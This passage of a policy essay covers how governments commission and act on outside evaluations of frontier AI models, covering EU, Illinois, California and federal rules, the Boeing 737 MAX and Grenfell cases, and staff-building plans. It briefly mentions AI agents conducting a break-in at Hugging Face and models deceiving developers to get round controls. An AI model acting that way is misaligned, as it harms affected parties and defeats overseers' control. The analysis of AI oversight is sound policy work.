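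The cost at the low threshold would be €38 billion, although this threshold produces four times as many false alarms. Officials who choose it should expect most of their alarms to be false, and should explain this in advance.

A developer would probably choose a different threshold, because it bears most of the loss from a false alarm while the public bears most of the harm from a missed danger. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of that harm, its own R is 2 and it will prefer the middle threshold. This is a strong reason for a public body to set the threshold itself, even when it buys the test from someone else.

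Officials will rarely know these numbers well. If only 1 per cent of models are dangerous, an alarm from the original test means about a 12 per cent chance of danger instead of 61 per cent. Estimates of the harm from a catastrophe differ even more. The calculation is still useful because an official can try a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

A public body can respond to an alarm by ordering a second test before deciding on a ban. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first, the chance that the system is dangerous is about 96 per cent after two alarms and about 33 per cent after an alarm followed by a pass. Because a second test costs far less than months of delay, the public body could set a lower score threshold for further testing than for restrictions.

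### Europe's Articles 92 and 93

The EU AI Act ties test results to consequences more directly than any of the American laws. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when it doesn't have enough information from the developer to judge compliance with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

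Article 93 gives the Commission the powers described earlier to demand safeguards or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can request safeguards if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Before the Commission requests any of these measures, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer. The Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding, which gives officials an option between accepting a promise and taking the model off the market.

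Article 93 contains no numerical threshold, so officials must argue in each case that the evidence is serious enough. The thresholds that contractors are developing under the AI Office's tender could make this easier, particularly if the Office adopts them before it tests any model.

Most outside evaluators will enter the European system through the voluntary code of practice. Developers who sign the code prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. According to *AI Audits*, a 2025 legal memo, Measure 7.4 calls on them to include any available results from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why there are none. Appendix 3.5 lists expectations for outside evaluations, including qualified evaluators, defined access and resources, and no interference.

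The developer chooses its outside evaluators. It might claim that it could find nobody qualified, which would be believable given the shortage of specialists. To judge such a claim, the AI Office needs its own view of who is qualified.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on the independence and qualifications that the code's outside evaluators should have. Applicants had to have done high-quality evaluations or prominent work on how to govern them. Organisations that hope to be hired as evaluators could therefore help write the requirements they would have to meet. This is hard to avoid because so few other people understand the work, but the Office should publish who took part and what they recommended.

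The workshop didn't cover the independent experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92. If these experts and developers' evaluators had to meet separate requirements, a company whose evaluator disagreed with the Commission's experts about a model could argue that its own evaluator was just as qualified. Using the same core requirements for both would prevent that argument.

### Annual audits in Illinois

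Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that makes it the only state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators in California and New York had removed audit requirements from their frontier AI bills. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to five and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

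The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and public reporting. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

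The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The finished report must list the people who did the audit and their conflicts of interest, describe the methods, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

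The full report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for the report, the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *AI Audits* describes an earlier Illinois bill that would have let the attorney general read the unredacted version. Without that right, the officials who would have to bring a case against a developer rely on the developer to decide what they can read.

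An audit that finds problems doesn't stop a company from deploying a model, but it can give the attorney general evidence for a civil action. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of revenue, while a European fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million. Publication of the audit report may worry such a company more than the penalty, because customers and investors will read it too.

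The law also lets the developer set the thresholds. Its framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own rules. A developer that sets its threshold too high can receive a favourable report even if it releases a dangerous model.

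Developers would not have to report most bad test results to the state quickly. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, unless it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so under these rules OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents' conduct met the definition of deception. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. A worrying result could appear in these summaries, which the developers write themselves.

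After the dismissals at OpenAI, it also matters whom employees can safely speak to. The law protects safety staff who report a serious danger if they report it to the state, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It doesn't mention outside auditors, so an employee who tells an auditor about a missing record would have to look for protection in another law.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that because the audits start in 2028, the field has roughly a year and a half to build the expertise they need. Illinois could use the time to publish a sample audit report, so that the first auditors don't each decide for themselves what "substantially complied" means.

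### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. The laws regulate the people who check AI systems but do not require frontier developers to hire them.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for independent verification organisations. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they intend to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also develop procedures for suspending organisations over conflicts of interest, misleading statements or poor security. A verifier may be paid by the company it assesses, as long as the payment is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding, but the law doesn't require it to tell them what it found in any model.

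An early version of the bill gave developers a strong incentive to use a verifier. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, having had an audit is relevant in such a case but not conclusive. This gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits, but also less reason to look for a lenient verifier. The change was probably for the better, because the presumption would have been most valuable to the companies with the most to hide.

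AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may offer or perform them. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not assess its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for the subject being audited. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

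The report goes to the audited company. It must state what the auditor couldn't assess and any material gaps in access, which would supply some of the information that Staufer and colleagues found missing from evaluation reports. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years. But the agency's power to investigate covers misconduct by auditors, who can lose their registration. Neither California law requires anyone to act if an auditor finds a serious danger.

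Newsom also assembled experts to advise on the missing duties. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they were due to recommend in November 2026 whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements.

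### Federal proposals and promises

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would make a new under secretary of commerce for AI security responsible for much of this system. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would require two kinds of check. A large developer would hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. The very largest developers, those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would also need an assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, so a company couldn't pass just by following a weak framework.

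The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to the calculation above, and its values will be just as hard to estimate. The bill would let the under secretary set minimum requirements for assessments and appoint expert panels on particular risks. But without an agreed way to estimate the benefits, two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test.

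To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its methods and prove its independence from the AI industry. If officials interpreted independence strictly, they might exclude groups that accept free computing from developers, which could leave few experienced applicants. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the verifier had verified failed to reach the standard. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

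This rule gives verifiers a reason to report problems, which the Illinois law largely fails to do. It could also encourage them to recommend corrections for every conceivable weakness to avoid being blamed for missing one. Officials would then have to work out which recommendations mattered. The bill would require each applicant to explain how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them.

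The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than Illinois does, because any loss of control of a frontier model would count, whether or not it injured someone. The bill could eventually replace part of the Illinois system, since the state can let developers comply with federal rules instead if those rules, including the ones on audits, are at least substantially equivalent to its own.

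President Trump's Executive Order 14409 already uses a secret threshold. National security agencies are to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and identify the models that exceed a certain level. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, which would leave nobody outside able to catch a mistake.

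The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. These centres have secure premises and are financially independent of AI developers. But they rely on government sponsors, and the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so a centre might hesitate to contradict an agency that could influence its next contract. Congress could reduce this problem by having the centre also send its findings to a committee with the necessary clearances.

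If the threshold is secret, developers can't train a model to score just below it. A public body could keep the questions and the exact threshold secret while publishing what kind of ability would count as dangerous and who makes the decision.

The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that signs it and then ignores an evaluator's warning may break a public promise without breaking any law.

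| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the report | What a bad result can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer | AI Office, through the Model Report | An evaluation under Article 92 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | AI Office, or the Commission if it appoints experts | The Commission | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developer | Developer in full; the state and public with redactions | A civil penalty if the developer broke the law |
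| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer; no duty to inform the state | No set consequence |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Audited company, from the state register | Audited company | No set consequence for the model |
| FRONTIER Act, not yet law | Developer for the compliance audit; government licenses verifiers for the largest | Commerce Department receives the verifiers' reports | Corrections by the developer; loss of licence for a verifier that missed the problem |
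| Executive Order 14409 | National security agencies do the assessment | Government | A request for early access |
| White House Accord | Developer | No legal right for officials | No legal consequence |

### Testing for show

A company can hire an evaluator mainly to reassure the public. It might choose tests that its model is sure to pass, or ask for a report too late to affect the release. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent this. About three-quarters of Californians surveyed by the Carnegie Endowment this spring said that government should require tests of advanced models.

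The main argument for a legal duty is that a voluntary system reaches only the companies that want to take part. A duty also protects a careful developer from losing business to a rival that skips the tests. An evaluator with a legal right to documents would not have to bargain for each one.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn in guidelines for policymakers that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to get the cooperation needed for deeper changes. An engineer who wants advice will show an evaluator the part of a system that worries them, but a compliance department will usually answer only the questions it has to.

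The Illinois law creates this kind of incentive. A developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. If a company promises 300 test runs and completes 250, the violation is easier to prove than if it had promised only "appropriate testing". The FRONTIER Act would partly correct this by having the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

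The law already required the factories in Gujarat to be audited, but their auditors reported mostly false results until the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. This supports O'Shaughnessy's warning that compulsion isn't enough. The improved system was also compulsory, though, so this isn't evidence for voluntary testing.

A law can make it harder for developers to do only the minimum by letting the public body choose part of the test. The developer would know that it must give access and fix serious problems, but not which extra scenarios officials would choose that year. Officials could choose those scenarios after seeing the developer's own results and have a second evaluator run them. *AI Audits* suggests another approach, which is to let regulators require an outside evaluation after events such as a major increase in a model's abilities, a safety incident or evidence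 that nobody can reproduce the developer's tests. This would reserve scarce evaluators for the cases where a result is most likely to change a decision, though somebody in government would still have to notice the event.

Public bodies can also do the minimum to comply, by commissioning a test and filing the report. To prevent this, the responsible official could publish a short decision after each important result, giving the threshold, the result, the action and the reasons. If the official decides not to act, the document should state what new evidence would change that decision.

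## Avoiding lasting dependence on outside expertise

An official who must publish the reasons for a decision needs to understand the test behind it. If only the supplier can explain the result, the supplier has in practice made much of the decision. Most governments that rely on outside evaluators expect to do so for only a few years, but the arrangement can become permanent without anyone choosing that.

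### How a temporary arrangement becomes permanent

People who run a test learn what can go wrong with it, such as a broken tool, a model that runs out of tokens or a grader that rejects a correct answer. An official who reads only finished reports rarely sees these problems and stops looking for them. Suppliers may not help, because private firms don't always have a reason to share what they learn from inside access. Stein and colleagues give the financial auditors in the Enron scandal as an example.

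The easiest sign of dependence to look for is that the regulator cannot rerun a supplier's test on a public model without the supplier's help. Another is a long series of reports in which officials found no mistakes. Even well-known programming tests contained many faulty questions, so a perfect record suggests that nobody is checking.

Outsourcing tests can also drive specialists away, because someone who joined a public body to test models may not stay to manage contracts. The number of specialists in an office settles at the number hired each year divided by the share who leave each year. With three hires a year and 20 per cent leaving, that is 15 people. If dull work raises the share to 40 per cent, the office shrinks to seven or eight, even though nobody has cut a post. It then has to buy more tests, so the remaining staff have less testing to do. Managers can detect this by recording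 how much time technical staff spend on tests and how many of those who leave join suppliers.

A supplier that briefs officials on new threats will tend to describe the ones it knows how to test for. The European contractors help the AI Office write its scenarios and thresholds. This is a reasonable way to start, but after a few years the official list of dangers may closely match the ones the suppliers offer tests for. A regulator should worry if it has never asked for a test that no supplier was offering, or if its staff can't explain why a threshold is where it is.

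Finally, a few small organisations can become single points of failure. Suppose a regulator has one supplier for each of five risks. Each supplier has a 10 per cent chance every year of closing, changing its priorities or losing its access, and the regulator replaces any it loses by the following year. Over three years, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

With two independent suppliers for each risk, the chance of losing both suppliers for the same risk in the same year is

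1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

Suppliers that share a funder, or need access from the same developer, may fail together, so the real figure would be higher. The sign of dependence is a test that no other organisation could run within, say, three months. METR advises the AI Office and also works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so if METR had a serious setback, the Office could lose an adviser and some of its best public evidence at the same time.

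### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. It relied on this arrangement when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. New flight-control software on the aircraft, called MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and used only one of two sensors. As the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure recounts, false sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

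The FAA asked specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to review its certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a regulator with far too few people. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500. The FAA assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, some of them new engineers with little airworthiness experience. It initially let Boeing approve about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans. It later delegated more of them, along with safety documents on MCAS, a flight control function, that it had first kept for its own review.

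The FAA would have found MCAS hard to judge from the documents alone. Boeing's description of the software was scattered across several of them, and the hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design. Boeing also stopped updating its safety assessment at Revision C of the software requirements. Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

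According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, extensive delegation is not unsafe in itself if the regulator stays engaged, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans independently. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can test that judgement, but a later audit supports their account of what the FAA didn't know. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A regulator can look for this weakness in advance by asking one of its own engineers to explain a critical system without the company's help.

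Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The technical review's explanation doesn't require the FAA to have favoured Boeing, because two overworked engineers can miss a software change even if they distrust the company that made it.

Like the FAA, AI regulators have small teams that oversee large companies, and AI developers change their systems late in development, as Boeing did. Boeing's rules on contact with the FAA also resemble the terms for evaluators at OpenAI. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had to try to settle problems inside the company before taking them to the agency, and submit a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA's engineers.

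The FAA case differs from AI regulation in important ways. The people who did the FAA's checks worked for Boeing, so the case is closer to a developer testing its own model than to SecureBio's work for the AI Office. The FAA had decades of expertise to lose, while most AI regulators are still acquiring theirs. The FAA could also ground the aircraft, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

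Rebuilding oversight is slow. The Department of Transportation's OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one on how the FAA handles new technology in existing aircraft models. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, describes a later audit that still found weaknesses in how the FAA identifies and resolves problems in Boeing's production.

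### The Building Research Establishment

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. The Building Research Establishment (BRE) had carried out key fire tests on the makes of insulation later used on the tower. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* explains that BRE was the national centre for building science research for 80 years, until the government privatised it in 1997. It then had to win commercial clients and bid for government research contracts.

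The government therefore gave up its own experts and then hired them back when it wanted advice, while they also worked for the industry. BRE kept its reputation after privatisation. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* quotes the public inquiry into the fire, which describes BRE as holding "a trusted position" in the construction industry and more widely. The magazine interprets the inquiry's findings as showing that commercial work corrupted BRE.

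Luke Bisby, a professor of fire and structures and an expert witness to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, named privatisation as a clear factor in the regulatory failure, according to The Construction Index's *Bisby report sets out Grenfell regulatory failings* (2022). But he also described how government authorities ignored or forgot recommendations for reform. The inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* has chapters on the warnings government received about combustible cladding and on its response to an earlier fire at Lakanal House. A public laboratory might have given better advice, but a department that ignores warnings can ignore its own laboratory too. The case is therefore good evidence that officials can go on trusting an adviser after its incentives change, but weaker evidence that public ownership would have prevented the fire.

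In AI, the closest parallel is a supplier that advises a government and also sells services to developers. An official should ask when someone independent last examined the supplier's work, and whether its owners or main customers have changed since then. METR is a poor match because it takes no payment from AI companies and was never part of government.

Like BRE before 1997, UK AISI is a public laboratory whose work other organisations trust. A future government could save money by turning it into a company, and its reports might look much the same for a while. Reversing such a decision is hard. London's mayor was asking for BRE's return to public ownership 25 years after its sale (Stone, 2022, *Sadiq Khan calls for building safety watchdog to be renationalised*).

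### Licensed laboratories under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The developer writes a document describing what the product protects and against which threats, then hires a commercial laboratory that the national scheme has approved. The laboratory tests the product, and a government certification body reviews its work and decides whether to issue a certificate. Germany's certification body is the Federal Office for Information Security, and the National Security Agency runs the scheme in the United States.

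Unlike the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, these bodies review each evaluation before they certify the product. They need experts who can question a laboratory's reasoning and refuse a certificate, but they don't need to repeat every test. Government experts also help write standard requirements for whole classes of product, so a laboratory doesn't decide alone what counts as secure.

A country can also join the international arrangement just to accept other members' certificates, without licensing any laboratories itself. This would suit a government that can't afford its own AI institute, but would leave it dependent on foreign experts. Even members don't automatically recognise each other's certificates for the most demanding evaluations.

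Common Criteria certification shares two problems with AI testing. The developer pays the laboratory, and the certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration, so an update can make it out of date. The main difference is that a firewall's developer can write down what it should do, whereas nobody can write down everything a general-purpose AI model should and shouldn't do. Governments could therefore license laboratories to run settled tests, such as a fixed set of virology questions, but it is too early to license them to judge whether a model is safe. The scheme shows that a government can use commercial testers and keep its own experts, though the number of certificates issued doesn't measure how many attacks the scheme has prevented.

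### Whether outside work can build skill in government

Supporters of outside evaluators can reply that officials become specialists by working with specialists. In joint testing, officials can choose some of the scenarios and run some of the tests themselves. A secondment can place an official with a supplier for six months, or bring one of the supplier's engineers into government, as long as the engineer doesn't review their employer's work. Shared software lets both sides inspect the same records, and training can teach the basics more efficiently than trial and error.

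This reply is right about how people learn, but it often reverses the order of events. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, the life sciences and several areas of cybersecurity, public bodies first learned through continued access to information. That let them write more standard guidelines, and over time private auditors took over some of the work. Governments that hire outsiders for AI are trying to start with private testing and build public skill from it. Aviation was one of these successes, so the 737 MAX case suggests that a public body can lose what it has learned if it delegates too much and keeps too few people on each project.

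The record of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best available evidence that a public body can buy outside work and still become a strong tester. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how, in its first year from November 2023, the institute built its own evaluation team, published results for four models from major companies, ran several pre-release tests and began joint testing with its American counterpart. AISI also wrote the testing software Inspect for its own use before releasing it publicly.

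The AI Security Institute organised its testing so that staff could do some of it on every important model. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If they showed a worrying increase in ability, staff spent another week or two on manual work, including new attacks and attempts to get better performance from the model. The most serious findings led to several weeks of full red teaming, sometimes including studies with human participants. A small regulator could copy this arrangement by running the automated tests itself and buying most of the rest. However, the institute warned that it did not yet know how reliably the quick tests would detect problems that the slower ones would find.

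Since then, UK AISI has spent millions of pounds on outside tests and continued to build difficult ones of its own, such as the simulated supply-chain attack, so the contracts have not eroded its expertise. But it began by hiring people who already had relevant experience, so its record provides little evidence on whether an office of contract managers could learn to test through secondments and courses. The safest conclusion is that outside work strengthens a public body that has its own testers, and that a body without any should hire a few before it signs a large contract.

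### Observe, rerun, modify, design

A public body can develop testing skills in four stages. The staff numbers and times in the table are rough estimates for one kind of risk, such as hacking.

| Stage | What officials do | Staff and skills | Check before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, six months | Follow a supplier's test from threat model to scoring and read the records | Two: a specialist in the risk and a software engineer | They reach their own conclusions from the records before they see the supplier's, and can explain any differences |
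| Rerun, six months | Run the test on a new model | Four, including a statistician | They match the supplier's score without help |
| Modify, one year | Change the budget, tools and instructions, and replace outdated questions | Six, including a specialist in elicitation | They can find most of the faults in a test and predict how their changes will affect the result |
| Design, from the third year | Choose a threat and build a new test for it | Up to 12, including people who write threat models and tasks | The test detects the ability in a model known to have it, and outside reviewers find no serious fault |

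Matching a score doesn't mean getting exactly the same number. Suppose the supplier and the officials each run 300 questions on a model that answers 60 per cent correctly. If luck affects every answer separately, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 300) = 0.04

or four percentage points. A gap of more than about eight points therefore needs an explanation. The two sides use the same questions, so the normal gap should be smaller than this.

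Officials can also estimate how good they are at finding faults. If they find 10 faults in a test, an outside reviewer finds 12, and six are on both lists, the test probably contains about

10 × 12 / 6 = 20

faults, so the officials found half of them. This assumes that the two searches were independent. Some faults are hard for everyone to spot, which means the true number is likely to be higher and the officials' share lower.

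Few public bodies could design their own tests for every risk. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat may take up to 12 auditors. A regulator with 12 people on one risk and four on each of four others would need 28 people, who would cost €4.2 million a year at €150,000 each. The European unit has about 36 people for all its work on the most powerful models, so it would have to hire more first. It could start by learning to rerun one test for each risk, and decide later which risk to design its first new test for.

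Total staff numbers can be misleading. Stein and colleagues counted about 1,800 auditing staff in American aviation, yet the office that oversaw Boeing had only two technical staff on the 737 programme. A regulator should count the people who can run each important test and aim for at least three. If each has an independent 25 per cent chance of leaving in a year, the chance of losing all three is under 2 per cent.

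Regulators also need to protect time for testing from urgent work. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA's engineers struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing Boeing. AI officials who have to answer every developer's letter will postpone learning to rerun a test, because nobody outside the office will notice the delay for a year or two. A manager could reserve two days a week for testing and report the results of each test to the legislature.

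The plan also needs a date for checking progress. Before extending a supplier's contract, officials should have to show which stage they have reached. If they fail the check, they may still need the supplier, but the extension should include joint testing and a new date for the check. An office that renews a three-year contract without being able to rerun any of the tests should admit that its reliance on the supplier is no longer temporary.

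### Work that can stay outside

A regulator should choose the threats and thresholds itself, make the final decision, and keep enough testing skill in-house to challenge a supplier. Outside organisations can do the rest as long as officials can check their work.

Some work is too infrequent to justify permanent staff. A regulator might need a large laboratory trial only once every few years, and a university or research company already knows how to recruit participants and run a laboratory. Licensed laboratories could run established tests on large numbers of models, as they do for computer security. This can greatly reduce the number of staff a regulator needs. In the regimes that Stein and colleagues studied, private auditors do most of the work for accounting, securities and radio devices, and the public bodies had about 30 people or fewer for each.

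Research on new dangers should also continue outside government, because independent groups can investigate dangers that officials consider unlikely. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres could keep specialist teams together for years without selling services to developers.

Governments can also lose expertise they have built. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the United States is cutting its expert workforce, and how the Supreme Court in June 2026 ended the long-standing rule that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. A regulator with excellent staff today may have few of them left after an election. Outside groups that can still run the tests would make it easier to rebuild that expertise.

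Outside groups can also check the government's own tests. UK AISI's staff once left the internet connected during a hacking evaluation, and any public laboratory will make other mistakes. A regulator could pay an outside group to rerun a few of the regulator's tests each year and let the group publish its findings without revealing the secret questions.
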